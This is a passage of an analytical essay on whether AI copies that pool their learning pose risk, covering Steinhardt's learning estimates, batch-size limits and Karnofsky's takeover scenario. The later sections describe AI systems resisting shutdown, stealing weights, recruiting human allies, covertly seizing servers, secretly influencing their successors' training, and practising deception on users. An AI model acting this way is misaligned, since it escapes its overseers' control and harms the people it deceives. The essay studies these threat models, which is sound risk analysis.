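McClendon's comparison was fairer, because he trained the specialists and the joint model with the same reinforcement learning method on the same tasks. The joint model completed only one to three more tasks than the merged models, but it earned more partial credit, passing an average of 54% of the checks on each task, compared with 46% and 45% for the merged models. McClendon warns against drawing strong conclusions from this gap, because he trained each model only once and one of the specialists also earned more partial credit than the merged models. He concludes that at this scale, merging offers no advantage to developers who can pool their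 data, though it may be a reasonable substitute for those who can't.

Merging did beat joint training in some experiments by Yadav and colleagues and by Prabhakar and colleagues. In *Updates, August 2026*, Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher who helped develop TIES-Merging, announced a delayed paper that aims to show "conclusively" that merging works better than joint training for teaching models to follow instructions (Raffel, 2026). The paper did not appear to be public by early October 2026. Even if it does show this, the result might not apply to facts that only one copy has encountered, because every copy can learn to follow instructions.

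## How much many copies would gain, and who could combine it

Even if a developer can combine what its copies learn, by merging forks or by pooled training, the risk argument requires two more conditions. The combined learning must exceed what any group of people could manage, and someone or something must use it to do harm.

### Steinhardt's 2,500 years a day

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt expected the copies of one large language model in 2030 to do, together, 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning every day. He credited the argument to Hinton and assumed Hinton's arrangement, in which a central server averages the copies' weight changes.

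The gain depends on how many copies learn at once, and Steinhardt estimated about a million copies in two ways. One estimate starts from the computers used to train a model, which can run it afterwards. Training takes far more computing than running. By his calculation, the computing that trained GPT-3 could have run it for 900 billion tokens. He put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, so this equals roughly 3,400 years of thinking.

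The 3,400 years should increase for later models. If developers enlarge a model and its training data together, *k* times as much computing for training is enough to run the model for √*k* times as many years. Steinhardt expected training runs to grow about 33,000-fold between GPT-3 and 2030, which would multiply the 3,400 years by about 180. He lowered this to 100, mainly because developers may run short of good text, and added a factor of four because GPT-3 was four times too big for the amount of computing used to train it. His estimate was 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 million to 10 million. These factors multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with his range. If the training run lasts no more than 1.2 years, the same computers can run at least 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 million copies at human speed.

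The other estimate starts from the number of users. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023. Steinhardt guessed that each received a few minutes' worth of text, which adds up to about 50,000 days' worth. With 250 million daily users, the total would be about a million days' worth, or about 2,740 years, which he rounded down to 2,500.

It is too early to check how much computing a developer will have in 2030, but the assumption that copies learn from every conversation isn't true of ChatGPT today, since its weights don't change in response to its users. Cursor's coding model comes closer. If the "billions of tokens" that Cursor collects in each five-hour cycle means two billion, it collects 9.6 billion a day, which at 500 tokens a minute is about 37 years of experience. A single coding product may therefore already collect about 1.5% as much experience as Steinhardt forecast,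 though the model doesn't necessarily learn from all of it.

Measuring learning in years of human study, as Steinhardt does, can also mislead. One reader of the forecast objected that a person with 2,500 years to study would look for gaps in her knowledge, follow some topics for decades and connect them. A chatbot answers the questions it gets, and people mostly ask it for things they expect it to do well.

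A million days of practice in parallel also differ from 2,740 years in a row. If a million people each play the saxophone for one day and pool what they learned, they will know a lot about beginners' mistakes, but none of them will have met the problems that come up in a player's tenth year. Copies can partly avoid this by combining their lessons often, so the gain depends on the number of rounds as well as the number of copies. Each round starts from what all the copies learned in the last one.

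### How many copies can usefully learn at once

Steinhardt thought that learning in parallel would lose little. He pointed out that developers routinely train on *batches* of millions of examples, where a batch is the set used for a single update to the weights. He also cited *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), which studied how large a batch can get before most of the extra examples are wasted.

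A small batch gives a noisy estimate of which way the weights should move. A larger one gives a better estimate, so training needs fewer steps. Once the estimate is nearly exact, though, adding examples hardly improves it. For a batch of size *B*, the researchers' formula gives

steps needed = *S*_min × (1 + *B*_crit / *B*)

examples needed = *E*_min × (1 + *B* / *B*_crit)

Here *S*_min is the fewest steps in which training can reach a given level of performance, however large the batch, and *E*_min is the fewest examples, however small the batch. *B*_crit is the *critical batch size*, at which training takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum examples. At a tenth of the critical size, training takes 11 times the minimum steps and 1.1 times the minimum examples. At ten times the critical size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum examples. Adding more copies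 cannot reduce the number of steps below *S*_min.

Steinhardt's million copies would produce about 8.3 million tokens a second, so a batch of "millions" of tokens covers about one second of their experience. The table shows how much of the 2,500 years would remain if the critical batch size were 10 million tokens and the server put everything the copies had experienced since the last update into one batch.

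| Time between updates | Tokens in each batch | Data needed, compared with the minimum | Useful learning per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8.3 million | 1.8 times | 1,360 years |
| 10 seconds | 83 million | 9.3 times | 270 years |
| 1 minute | 500 million | 51 times | 49 years |
| 1 hour | 30 billion | 3,001 times | 10 months |

A developer could avoid most of this waste by storing the experience and training on it in smaller batches. Batches of 10 million tokens would require 72,000 sequential updates a day. Alternatively, each copy could take several training steps on its own between merges, as in DiLoCo, though the copies would then diverge somewhat. Parallel learning can be efficient, as Steinhardt says, but only if the updates process experience as fast as the copies generate it.

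### Similar work and varied work

The critical batch size varies enormously. McCandlish and colleagues found values from about 20, for a small network that learned to reproduce images of house numbers, to more than 10 million for a system that played the video game Dota 2. They could roughly predict it from how much the examples disagree:

*B*_crit ≈ (variance of the gradient across examples) / (size of the average gradient)²

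Suppose a model has one weight and the average gradient is 1. If every copy's experience gives a gradient of exactly 1, the variance is 0 and a second copy adds nothing. If the gradients vary with a standard deviation of 10, the variance is 100 and the critical batch size is about 100. Averaging the gradients from 100 copies reduces the standard deviation to 1, the same size as the average gradient, and adding more copies beyond that helps less and less.

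A million instances that all reset passwords would therefore soon have little to teach one another, but they could keep contributing for longer if they were spread over hospitals, law firms and laboratories. The Dota results support this. The limit was much higher for the full game, in which two teams of five roam the whole map, than for a restricted one-on-one version. The researchers suspect the wider range of situations made the gradients vary more. The limit also tends to rise by a factor of ten or more during training, perhaps because a model learns the easy, common patterns first. So a model that has finished its main training may be able to use more copies than a new one.

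Varied work can require more data, however. The minimum number of examples equals the critical batch size times the minimum number of steps, so if the steps stay the same, a task that can use ten times as many copies also needs ten times as much data. The formula also treats every difference between examples as noise around one correct average, but for the risk argument, some of those differences are valuable. Averaging dilutes a lesson that only one copy learned, so training can be efficient by this measure even if the model never learns that lesson.

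McCandlish and colleagues claim only that this theory predicts the critical size to within an order of magnitude, assuming well-chosen learning rates. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, questions whether gradient noise is a reliable guide. It also reports that the critical size changes during training. The researchers started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on, and a language model with a billion weights reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

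Making models bigger may not raise the limit by itself. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depended mainly on how much data a model learned from and much less on its number of weights. These results all come from training on a fixed kind of data or in a game, so applying them to copies that learn on the job takes some guesswork.

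### How much each experience teaches

Steinhardt's estimate also assumes that a copy learns as much from a day's experience as a person would. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár has objected that the claimed advantage of shared learning depends on how much a network learns from each experience. If a network needs a thousand examples to learn what a person learns from one, 2,500 years of experience would teach it only as much as a person learns in 2.5 years.

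The best reply is that 2.5 years of learning in a day is still about 900 times as fast as one person. With a million copies, each would have to learn a million times less than a person from the same experience before the group learned no faster than one person. If the server updated the weights only once a minute, the 2,500 years in the table would fall to 49, but even if each copy learned a thousand times less than a person from the same experience, the group would still gain about 18 days of human learning per day.

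This reply works for lessons that many copies encounter, but not for a lesson that turns up once, because there are no other examples to make up for slow learning. A developer can train on the same record many times, but someone first has to notice that the record matters. Copies also can't speed up the events they learn from. If a crop takes four months to grow, even a million copies have to wait four months for the harvest. Steinhardt himself lists the time and cost of gathering data as a limit on what his 2030 model could do.

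Parallel learning should therefore help most where experience is plentiful and feedback is quick. Conversation meets both conditions, and Steinhardt saw a danger there. A million copies that each talk with users for one hour gather a million hours of conversation, or 114 years, which is more than anyone hears in a lifetime. He wrote that con artists become good at deceiving people by practising on hundreds of victims, and a model could practise on far more. Persuasion also suits averaging, because what works on one person often works on others. If premise 5 is true of anything soon, it seems more likely to be a skill like persuasion than the insight that joins two rare pieces of expertise.

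### Who can change the weights

Merging forks or retraining a central model requires writing a new weights file. That takes permission to change the file, computing power for the training, and access to the forks or to records of what the instances did. A developer has all three, but an ordinary instance has none of them. In Hinton's and Steinhardt's accounts, "the copies share what they learn" means that a developer's server collects the lessons and distributes them.

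When a developer combines what its copies learned to improve its product, that supports premises 4 and 5: someone can do the combining, and the result may be a capability no human group has. It doesn't establish the harm that premise 1 needs, which would have to come from people who misuse the model, as in Steinhardt's example of manipulation, or from the model itself, if it has goals its developer did not intend. The developer can also test each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does, and withhold a dangerous one.

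If AI systems pooled their knowledge for their own ends, that would support premise 4 and help explain the harm in premise 1. They could do this in several ways, some of which need very little access.

The easiest way for copies to share what they learn is to exchange notes or messages, which pass on facts and plans better than skills. Copies could also try to influence the next version through their output, if the developer trains on it. People reading the output might not notice this influence, as in subliminal learning. But the developer chooses the data and runs the training, so this would be an unreliable way to pass on a particular skill.

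To merge their own weights, AI systems would need a copy of those weights and computers outside their developer's control. With an open model, the weights are already public. With a closed one, the systems would have to steal them or misuse the developer's own computers. Systems that had managed this would already have largely escaped human control, so merging could make them more dangerous but could not have caused the escape.

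This distinction between developer and instance holds only while people run the training. A developer might let AI agents manage its training jobs, choose the data and decide which forks to merge. The developer would then have given those agents write access, and the question would be whether people still checked how they used it.

### Whether the danger depends on combining at all

Holden Karnofsky makes a case for danger from AI no smarter than people, and it does not mention merging. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that sheer numbers could be enough. He imagines that around 2036 someone trains an AI that can do roughly any intellectual job a person could do remotely from a computer. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing that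 trained it could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. Its owner could run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce 5% to 10% as large as the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky expects this population to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks they could win if they then co-ordinated against humanity. Even if people tried to switch off the servers, he thinks a large population of AIs could probably find a way to keep running. They might recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work.

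This argument relies on premise 2 and a version of premise 1, but it does not require the copies to combine what they learn. In a footnote, Karnofsky suggests that they could co-ordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. Email works just as well between unrelated models, so the argument does not depend on the shared-base condition either. He expects the danger to be greater if AIs all over the world take part. Shulman's argument about groups of uploads also does not depend on premise 4.

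But Karnofsky makes two large assumptions, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they will work together to do it, and he leaves the reasons for later essays. He argues only that such an attack could succeed if it happened. Identical weights might make co-operation easier, but copies that learn different things in different jobs could develop different goals, and they might also expose one another.

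Steinhardt's numbers are also uncertain. Using the square-root rule from his forecast, he calculated that the compute for a training run of 10³⁰ calculations would be enough for closer to 18 million years of work. Eighteen million copies would be less than half a percent of the working-age population, so they would have to rely more on growth, or on being better than the people they faced. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, which could make them less useful than an equal number of different experts.

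Premise 4 would add more to Karnofsky's argument if the copies were fewer and their skills more ordinary. It could also affect when his scenario begins. He starts with an AI that can already do almost any remote job. An earlier model might have broad knowledge but still be bad at most jobs because it had never done them. If its developer could pool what the copies learned at work, the model might reach that starting point sooner. If not, the scenario could still begin later, once a developer had trained a capable enough model in some other way.
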